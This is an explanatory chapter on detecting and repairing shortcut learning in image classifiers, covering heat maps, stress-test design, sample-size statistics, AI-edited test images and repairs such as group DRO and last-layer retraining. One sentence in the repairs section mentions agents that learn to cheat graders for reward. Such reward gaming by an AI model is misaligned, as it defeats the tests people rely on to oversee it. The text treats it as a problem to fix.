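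In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps on models with planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the model an image that contained it, the maps usually highlighted it, but they were much less reliable for blur.

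The maps also produced false alarms. On X-rays of hands, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, scoring their visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, but still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In half of the conditions, they warned participants about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for the model that relied on a shortcut were as follows.

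| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more doubtful of the model, but not enough to reject it. Only people who received both a warning and a test of named concepts rejected it, and that test requires someone to name the concept first.

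*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a common measure for comparing them. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for faulty and sound models. However, a tester with only the faulty model has no maps from a sound model for comparison.

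More recent evidence gives a stronger reason for caution. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal.

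Five heat map methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, even for networks trained on images without it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter. A bright marker on a heat map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, much weaker than the evidence DeGrave and colleagues got by swapping the markers.

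Heat maps can also miss a shortcut when the cue is absent from the image being examined. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to rely on a patch that the researchers had added to some training images. When it misclassified a sheep in a picture without the patch, the heat map highlighted the sheep. The researchers found the cause only when they traced the error back to the training images.

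Combining heat maps from many images can help testers find cues that are rare or appear in different places. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added up the highlighting for each kind of object or region and detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. Another approach groups similar heat maps and asks a person to inspect each group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this approach worked poorly when cues were complex and when very few images contradicted the shortcut.

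### Cues that escape every search

Requiring several detection methods to agree reduces false alarms, but it can also miss weak shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 automatic detectors on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut when there was none, and requiring at least seven to agree removed these false alarms. When the researchers planted a weak shortcut, only five detectors found it, so the same requirement would have missed it.

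The hardest cues to find are unrecorded and spread over the whole input. For example, a scanner might leave a faint pattern of noise across every X-ray. If nobody recorded which scanner was used, an audit cannot rank it. Blacking out the lungs leaves the pattern in the rest of the image, so that test could show that a cue exists, but not what it is. A heat map would have no particular place to highlight. Information about race in X-rays presents a similar problem because it was not confined to any one region.

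Methods for finding unsuspected shortcuts can fail when a cue matches the label in every available example. Such a cue has the highest possible utility, but G-AUDIT's corrected measure of detectability stops working because the cue never varies among patients with the same diagnosis. Grouping a model's errors doesn't help either, because a model that follows the cue makes none on these examples. UNMASK's first check also fails because no example pairs the cue with a different label. Masking or editing can still reveal the cue, but only if testers can separate it from the evidence that the model should use.

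Some conditions never vary in the available data. For example, searching images from familiar cameras could not have shown how each copy of D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease model would respond to a new type of camera.

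## How is a stress test for shortcuts built and read?

Once testers have identified a cue that a model might depend on, they can check whether it does. A stress test starts from a requirement specific enough for the model to clearly fail, such as "swapping the hospital's mark should change the answer on no more than 5% of X-rays". A requirement like "the model should be robust" is too vague for any result to contradict. D'Amour and colleagues call an explicit statement of how a model will behave a "contract". The held-out test also checks a contract, but only one about average performance on data like the training data.

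The work then goes in this order:

1. State the requirement in a form that a result could contradict.
2. Name the cue, and decide what the right answer should be when it changes.
3. Choose the type of test.
4. Fix the number of cases and the pass mark before running the model.
5. Test several retrained copies, including the one that will go into use.
6. Report the worst group as well as the mean.

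Setting the pass mark before the test stops testers from adjusting it to fit the result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends publishing the decision criteria in advance for this reason. Testers need several copies because the random-seed experiments revealed differences between copies. If only some copies fail, the developers may use one that passes, but they should confirm its result on fresh cases, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

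A mean score across test conditions can hide a serious failure. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which discusses detectors of AI-generated images, points out that high scores in several easy conditions can offset a very low score in another. It recommends reporting the worst score and the spread across conditions alongside the mean.

### Three types of test

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y is the right answer, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

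A stratified test sorts ordinary test cases by some attribute A and compares the groups. In a group a with n_a cases,

accuracy(a) = (1/n_a) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], summed over the cases with Aᵢ = a.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. To look for a shortcut, testers can make a group for each combination of cue and label. For example, the model that uses only the hospital mark is wrong about every ill patient at hospital B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

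A shifted test uses cases from a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in a chosen way, and measures

drop = accuracy on P − accuracy on P′.

Testers might collect X-rays from a third hospital, or blur the ones they have.

A contrastive test applies a change T to each of n inputs and compares the model's answers before and after:

change rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)].

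If the change should not affect the right answer, the rate should be close to zero. Testers can also remove the signs of a disease, in which case a model that still answers "ill" has failed.

| Type of test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Which groups the model does badly on | Why it does badly on them, or how it would do on groups missing from the data |
| Shifted | Whether average performance survives a particular change | Which part of the change caused a drop |
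| Contrastive | Whether changing a particular cue changes the answer | How often the cue will mislead the model in use |

A stratified test can wrongly suggest a shortcut when one group's cases are harder. A shifted test at a new hospital changes the patients, scanners and labelling habits all at once. A contrastive test keeps all of these constant, but it depends on an edit that changes only the cue.

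### Swapping the hospital mark

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer of the two-hospital model trains a new version, which uses the lungs as well as the mark. Testers take 200 X-rays, half from each hospital, and replace each mark with the other hospital's. The lungs stay the same, so the right answers do too. The model changes its answer on 62 images, or 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 37%. (Such intervals are designed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) Even the lower end is far above the 5% that the requirement allowed.

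Some of the 62 changes might come from the editing. A pasted patch can leave a visible edge, and in a borderline case almost any alteration might change the answer. To check whether the model is responding to the mark or to any pasted patch, the testers paste a plain patch of the same size into an empty corner of the same 200 images, leaving the marks in place. Only 4 answers (2%) change. A stricter control would replace each mark with one from another X-ray from the same hospital, which would alter the same corner without changing what the mark indicates.

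The effect on accuracy could be much smaller than 31 points. Suppose 36 of the 62 answers change from right to wrong and the other 26 from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by only 10 cases out of 200, or 5 points. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, separate these outcomes. If h is the share of answers that go from right to wrong, r the share that go from wrong to right, and w the share that go from one wrong answer to another, then

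fall in accuracy = h − r, and change rate = h + r + w.

With only two labels, w is zero. Testers cannot recover h and r from the two accuracy figures alone, so they need to keep the paired answers.

The model's confidence can also change when its answer doesn't. If its confidence in a right answer falls below the threshold for abstention, a person has to handle the case, but neither accuracy nor the change rate measures this. Because the mark can affect the confidence score without changing the answer, 31% is not the share of images on which the model uses the mark. Recording the scores as well as the answers would show more of the mark's influence.

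### How many cases does a test need?

For an accuracy of p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is 11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 680 cases. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

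Many medical studies test AI models on few cases. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, cite a median test set of 62 cases from a review of 2023 conference papers on programs that outline organs or other structures in medical images. In their own simulations, based on 24 tasks with 19 models each, reliable confidence intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the performance measure. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report such intervals when they seek approval for AI-based medical devices.

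The usual formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 50 cases right, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that two alternatives, the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals, remain reliable with few cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval did well on small pass-or-fail tests. For the 4 changes in the control above, the Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5%.

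A simple rule covers tests with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, a result that Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. No failures in 50 cases therefore still leaves room for a rate of about 6%, and no failures in 200 for 1.5%. To plan a test, *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) turns this calculation round:

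N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p),

where c is the desired confidence and N is the number of cases that the model must pass without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 cases. For 0.1% they need about 3,000.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more test cases than setting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 0.5% failure rate and a 1% failure rate.

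These calculations assume independent cases. Several X-rays of one patient, or several questions written from one template, tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. A common correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If 200 X-rays came from 20 patients with 10 images each and the correlation were 0.1, they would count as about 105 independent cases. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends statistical models that account for the clusters directly.

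Worst-group accuracy can also look too low when groups are small. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and the test has 50 cases per group. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 71%. Testers should report an uncertainty interval for each group and retest a surprisingly bad group on new cases before concluding that the model has a shortcut.

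### Testing by changing the model

Some attributes, such as age, are hard to edit in an image and have a legitimate link to disease. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

Their method changes the model instead of the image. They took a network that detects effusion in chest X-rays and added a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they multiplied the adjustments from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor increases the information about age in the network's internal features, and a negative one reduces it. They trained 125 networks, using 25 factors with five random seeds each.

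They then measured how strongly each network encoded age and how unfair it was. To measure encoding, they froze the network's features, trained a simple age predictor on them and recorded the predictor's average error in years. A network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, while guessing the average age every time gave 13.6. To measure unfairness, they estimated how steeply the network's sensitivity and false alarm rate changed with the patient's age. On their scale, 0 means no trend and 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of age. If the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, this is evidence of a shortcut.

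The researchers repeated this with two altered sets of training data. They removed examples from one to strengthen the link between age and effusion, and from the other to weaken it.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
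| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

The negative correlations indicate a shortcut, because a small age error means the network encodes age strongly. The biased data also produced a slightly higher AUC than the original data (0.901 compared with 0.882), so anyone who compared only AUCs would have preferred the less fair networks.

The strength of a network's age encoding was not enough to show whether it was unfair. Among networks that encoded age about equally (with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, but by 47% after training on the biased data. This supports the earlier caution about race in X-rays. However, in a network that detects enlarged hearts, Brown and colleagues found that stronger encoding of race was associated with greater unfairness (a correlation of 0.47). Some of the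 fairer versions performed as well as the original.

Results for a skin-condition model were less clear. The model was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients, but its unfairness did not depend significantly on how strongly it encoded age (a correlation of −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Other explanations include differences in how the condition looks across groups and uneven label quality. But −0.18 is not much weaker than the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The method tests whether a shortcut is statistically detectable, not how strong it is, so results near the threshold call for caution. It also requires demographic records and examines a family of newly trained models instead of the one already in use.

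### Test images made by AI

Swapping marks by hand is practical for one cue but not for hundreds. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the editing of photographs. One AI model writes a caption for a photograph. A language model then changes one part of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, but not the object to be recognised. An image generator redraws the photograph to match the new caption, changing as little else as possible. Automatic filters discard captions that would change the correct label, as well as images that don't reflect the edit. The model being tested then classifies both the original and the edited photograph.

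The researchers tried this on 15 ImageNet categories that models often recognise by their surroundings. As a control, they had the generator redraw each photograph without any edit.

| Model | Original photographs | Redrawn without an edit | Redrawn with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

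Redrawing alone had almost no effect, so the drops came from the edits. Changes to the background had the largest effect on the models' confidence. ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies pulling it, a dependence that the ordinary test could not expose.

Some of the drop may come from edits that made the original label wrong. One edit, for example, turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited images and, on average, judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the models got the other 5% wrong because of bad edits, that could explain up to about 4 points of the drop, which is nearly all of ConvNeXt's drop.

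An edit can also add or remove other cues, because image generators learn correlations from their own training data. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem when applying LANCE's method to chest X-rays. When prompted for an X-ray without the collapsed lung, the generator also removed the chest drain that doctors had inserted to treat it. Such an image cannot show whether a classifier relies on the drain. The paper's own method, also called RadEdit, uses one mask to select the area that should change and another to protect areas that must stay the same.

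They used it to remove the signs of disease while keeping the suspected shortcut cue, so the right answer for every edited image was "no disease". For each condition, they tested one model trained on data with a strong shortcut cue and another trained on more suitable data.

| Condition and training data | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, with ill and healthy patients from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
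| COVID-19, with both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, with few drains in patients without the condition | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, with different data and extra training to outline the lung damage and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second model for each condition serves as a control. If editing had spoiled the images, this model should have done badly too, but it didn't. That is good evidence that the first model relied on the cue, though a more robust model might also be better at ignoring faint traces of editing. Editing also produced cases that are rare in real data. The researchers had only 16 real test images that showed a drain but no collapsed lung, and editing gave them more than 600.

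### Do artificial changes predict real ones?

Many robustness tests add blur, noise or artificial snow to photographs because these changes are easy to make. Such tests are useful as forecasts only if models that handle these changes well also handle real ones well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

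They first had to separate robustness from general quality. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% after a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses more but still does better after the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend line β to ordinary models, which gives the accuracy to expect after a shift from the accuracy before it. They defined

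effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(accuracy before the shift).

A positive value means that a model does better after the shift than an ordinary model of the same quality would.

Effective robustness to artificial damage correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs. For adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations calculated to mislead a model, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual kinds of damage, such as blur or altered brightness, were better predictors, but none was consistently good across the real shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) later showed that carefully chosen artificial changes can predict real robustness better than the standard sets do.

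Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested models that label each part of a street scene, as a self-driving car might need to. Average performance under 15 kinds of artificial damage correlated at 0.759 with performance in real bad weather and darkness, though the match varied greatly by condition.

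| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a change that looks right to a person may not make the best test. The results for fog and night don't support the researchers' conclusion that artificially damaging images is a reliable substitute for collecting real ones.

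The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues compared performance directly, and better models tend to do better on both artificial and real images. Taori and colleagues removed this effect before calculating their correlations. Tests with artificial damage can therefore help separate weak models from strong ones, but they provide little evidence about whether a technique for making models robust will work on real changes.

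Results also depend on the strength of the change. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that models can rank differently under mild and strong versions of the same change, which a single averaged score does not show. Testers should therefore use several strengths, including those they expect in practice.

Artificial changes can also help testers choose which images to put through more expensive real-world tests. Wei and colleagues took photographs that a model had classified correctly, damaged each one in 18 ways and ranked the photographs by the model's average confidence in the right label. They then checked which photographs the model got wrong when a camera rephotographed them from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions, across 44 models, the 20% of photographs with the lowest average confidence included 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. Ranking by confidence in the undamaged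 photographs instead found 58% and 36%. Under the most extreme print conditions, however, the ranking based on damaged photographs was hardly better than chance.

### When a test becomes a training target

Once a test is public, developers can train on similar cases or choose the model with the best score. A model may then pass because it has learned a rule that fits the test but not the requirement, which is the problem the test was supposed to detect. Among the models Taori and colleagues tested, 86 used special measures to improve robustness. These worked against artificial damage but gave little or no consistent benefit on real shifts in the data.

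Tests built from one model's mistakes can become outdated especially quickly. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A language test called Swag also used automatic filtering to keep questions that existing models found difficult. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. The newer models may still have used shortcuts, because the filtering removed only questions that older models could answer, and those models may have relied on different cues.

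Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test cases private. Developers should also report how much worse a model does on new kinds of test than on familiar ones. Private cases help only if developers don't use the results to choose between models, because repeatedly picking the best scorer can fit a model to the test even if developers never see the cases.

### What a pass allows one to conclude

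Suppose the developer removes the marks from the training images, trains a new model and repeats the swap test on 200 X-rays, and this time no answers change. By the rule of three, the testers can be 95% confident that swapping the marks would change fewer than 1.5% of this model's answers on similar X-rays. The model could still use other traces of the hospital that the swap leaves in place, like those in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. A model that always answered "healthy" would also pass, so the testers still need to measure accuracy in each group.

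Even a perfect test result sets no limit on how often a model fails in situations the test left out. Suppose 30% of a hospital's X-rays come from portable machines, the test included none of these, and the model gets every one of them wrong. The model could pass the test without an error and still be wrong on 30% of the hospital's X-rays. To apply the result to a hospital, testers need a reason to believe the test cases resemble the hospital's own. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, used to test language models, with 9,089 real user queries. On average, the requests were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, so the sets may still resemble real attacks.

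A pass is also much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Kaur calculates that 520 cases without a failure lower the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The same result lowers the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3, because a run without failures was likely at either rate. Where a rare failure could kill someone, the developer may be unable to afford enough test cases, and will then need other kinds of evidence or a way to limit the harm.

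## What can be done once a shortcut is found?

Developers who find a shortcut can change the training data or method, switch to another copy of the model, restrict the current model's use, or withdraw it. The choice depends mainly on whether the model also uses the intended cue and on how many examples the developers have where the shortcut cue predicts the wrong label.

Changing the data or the training can remove the cause, but the new model must then go through every test again. Choosing another trained copy of the model is quicker, but it can help only if the problem is underspecification rather than a conflict between the training data and the intended use. For an agent that has learned to cheat, changing the data mostly means fixing the tasks and graders so that cheating no longer earns the reward.

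Restricting use makes sense if the model works under conditions that its users can recognise. A detector of collapsed lungs that relies on chest drains could still sort an archive of old X-rays, but an emergency department should not use it. Developers can also make a system abstain in cases they know are unsafe. Neither measure would help with the model that reads only the hospital mark, because it does no better than guessing within either hospital. The hospitals should withdraw it. Withdrawal is also the safest choice when errors could cause serious harm and staff have a good method to return to. But if the old method misses more patients than the model does, withdrawing the model also causes harm.

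### Balancing the data

The simplest repair is to make the cue useless in training. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure the link between a cue a and a label y by

B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a),

and take the largest value over all pairs. A value of 1 means that the cue and the label are independent. In the two-hospital example, hospital A supplied 91% of the ill patients but only half of all patients, so the value is 1.82.

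Developers could reduce it to 1 by keeping 40 ill and 40 healthy patients from each hospital, but that would leave only 160 of the 2,000 X-rays. They would lose fewer by matching the hospitals' rates of illness. Keeping everything from A, plus the 40 ill patients and 60 of the healthy ones from B, would give both hospitals a rate of 40% and leave 1,100 X-rays, including those of every ill patient. However, only 100 of them would come from B, and the model would overestimate the risk of illness unless the developers adjusted its probabilities afterwards. They could also keep all the X-rays and give the rare combinations more weight.

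All of this requires every example to be labeled for the cue. When developers have cue labels, simple balancing can perform about as well as more elaborate methods, as Dharmasiri and colleagues note. Without them, developers might guess which examples contradict the shortcut, for instance by choosing those that are difficult for a first model. In tests on ten datasets, some selections of this kind weakened the link between cue and label, but the models trained on them were not reliably more robust.

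### Editing the data

Developers can also edit the cue, for example by replacing each hospital's mark with one chosen at random. This lets them keep every example without labeling the cue's value in each one, but they need a way to find and change the cue.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested this on pictures of water birds and land birds. The background matched the bird type in 95% of the training pictures, and the presence or absence of a watermark matched it in 90%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. These edits were exact because the pictures were composites of separate birds and backgrounds. With edits by an AI image editor, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.9%. The editor rarely damaged the object, but across the experiments only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

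An edit that alters the object while keeping the old label is more dangerous, since it teaches the model that the intended cue is unreliable. Alavi calculated how many such edits a simple linear model can tolerate. If the intended cue is right with probability p, and one unedited shortcut cue is right with probability ρ, every group stays correct only while the share of bad edits is below

(p − ρ) / (2p − 1).

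With p = 0.95, the limit is 17% when ρ is 0.8 but under 6% when ρ is 0.9. Bad edits also hurt image networks. When the edits covered only the background, making 5% of them bad reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Developers should therefore check a sample of the edits by hand before training on them.

Some methods edit images without anyone having to name the cue. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for the parts of a picture whose removal pushes the model towards a wrong answer, blurs or fills in those parts, and trains the model to give the original answer anyway. For one model, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renderings of the same objects. However, the method can hide intended cues as well as shortcut cues.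 The gains suggest that the model learned to use more of each picture, but it may still rely on a particular shortcut.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so small groups have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest group loss instead:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. The groups are usually the combinations of cue and label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sums up the basic idea as finding the group with the largest loss, training on that group alone, and repeating. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the process more stable by giving each group a weight q_g that changes gradually. In the form that *CTC-DRO* (2025) gives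 for batches of examples, each step multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

Suppose that, partway through training, the two-hospital model gives a probability of 60% to whichever answer the mark suggests. Its loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51 when the mark is right and −log 0.4 = 0.92 when it is wrong. The four groups start with weights of 25% each, and η is 1. (Real training uses smaller steps.)

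| Group | Share of all patients | Loss | Group weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill at A | 20% | 0.51 | 20% |
| Healthy at A | 30% | 0.92 | 30% |
| Ill at B | 2% | 0.92 | 30% |
| Healthy at B | 48% | 0.51 | 20% |

Each patient pushes the model's reliance on the mark up by 0.4 if the mark is right, or down by 0.6 if it is wrong. Ordinary training weights the groups by size, so the net push is 0.68 × 0.4 − 0.32 × 0.6 = +0.08, and reliance on the mark grows. With the new weights, the net push is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.20, and reliance shrinks, mainly because the 40 ill patients at B now count for 30% of the total instead of 2%.

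Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO does not help if the network can memorise its training examples. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut cue. Both ordinary training and group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new pictures. Both had fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce in any group. The researchers then penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, which kept the networks from memorising. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO, but was only 37.8% with ordinary training under the same penalty.

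They also compared group DRO with giving rare groups more weight from the start, after tuning each method.

| Task and shortcut cue | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary training | Fixed extra weight | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair; gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another; negation | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

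Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points. Fixed weights, a simpler method, achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks. They failed on the language task, apparently because they gave the rare group too much weight relative to the others. Both methods need cue labels for all the training examples, but not for the inputs the model receives in use.

### Retraining only the last layer

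A network's earlier layers turn an input into a list of features, and its last layer combines these into an answer. A network that relies on a shortcut may still compute features for the intended cue but give them too little weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore freezes the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a small set of examples in which every combination of shortcut cue and label is equally common. Only that set and the examples used to choose the final model need to be labeled for the shortcut cue.

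Alavi reran both methods on several image datasets, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and shortcut cue | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds; background | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| Cars; background and a second object | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| Blond hair; gender | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Dogs; one background per breed | 55.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
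| Dogs; several backgrounds shared by several breeds | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

DFR did better than group DRO on four of the five and took much less computing. But it can only use features the network has already learned. Alavi also trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcut cues, each of which was right 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 43.6% with DFR, 34.4% with group DRO, and 70.9% with all four cues randomised in the training pictures. All four cues would be wrong by chance in only one picture in 160,000, and there were 8,000 training pictures, so the methods that rely on counterexamples had almost none for the worst groups.

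Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In a language test, Alavi trained a model on sentences rewritten in 12 ways, and its accuracy on a set designed to expose shortcuts rose only from 59.0% to 64.7%. Developers build most current systems by training a model on huge general datasets and then adapting it to a task. It remains unclear how to remove shortcuts from such models, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

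### When few examples contradict the shortcut

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study that compared five repairs when counterexamples were very scarce. They used five image datasets:

- artificial pictures of a small square, where the task was to judge the square's brightness and the shortcut cue was the brightness of the background;
- faces that were smiling or not, with a watermark that was more or less opaque;
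- faces with or without blond hair, with gender as the cue;
- tissue with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts;
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with the follicle's size as the cue.

For each of the first four datasets, they built two versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings and the final model). In one version, the cue matched the label in 98% of images. In the other, the cue was strongly linked to only one of the two labels. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The follicle dataset had 1,507 images and kept its natural imbalance, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

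The researchers first trained a network normally on each of the nine versions, then applied every repair to these same faulty networks. Besides group DRO and DFR, they tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which both find the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters images so that the network's answer changes and shows them to a teacher. If the teacher judges that an altered image still belongs to its original class, CFKD adds it to the training data with that label. These figures are averages over the nine versions, calculated from the study's results.

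| Repair | Cue labels needed? | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 65% | 22% |
| DFR | Yes | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71% | 48% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75% | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 79% | 61% |
| CFKD | No, but it needs a teacher | 84% | 63% |

DFR had only 32 images for retraining in most cases, 8 from each group, and the faulty network usually classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 71%, the best result of any method on that dataset. CFKD did best overall but failed on one version of the cancer images, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42% to 36%. The researchers could not tell why, because judging the altered images would have required a pathologist.

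Choosing the final model was a problem for every method that used cue labels. With two validation images per rare group, the measured accuracy for each of those groups can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that classifies about 20% of a group correctly will get both images right about 4% of the time, so a search through 100 equally poor settings would turn up about four that look perfect. For P-ClArC on the follicles, the chosen model had a mean group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images, while a model with one setting changed had 81.1%. Labels made by automatically grouping heat maps usually made results worse, and for four of the nine versions the grouping produced no usable labels.

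The ranking of the methods is less certain than the size of the gaps suggests. Bender is one of the inventors of CFKD. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method used information unavailable to the others. DFR normally uses data held back from the original training, and developers normally train with group DRO from the start instead of applying it to a finished network. The study does show that repairs that work well with hundreds of counterexamples can achieve little with eight.

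### How removing one shortcut can expose another

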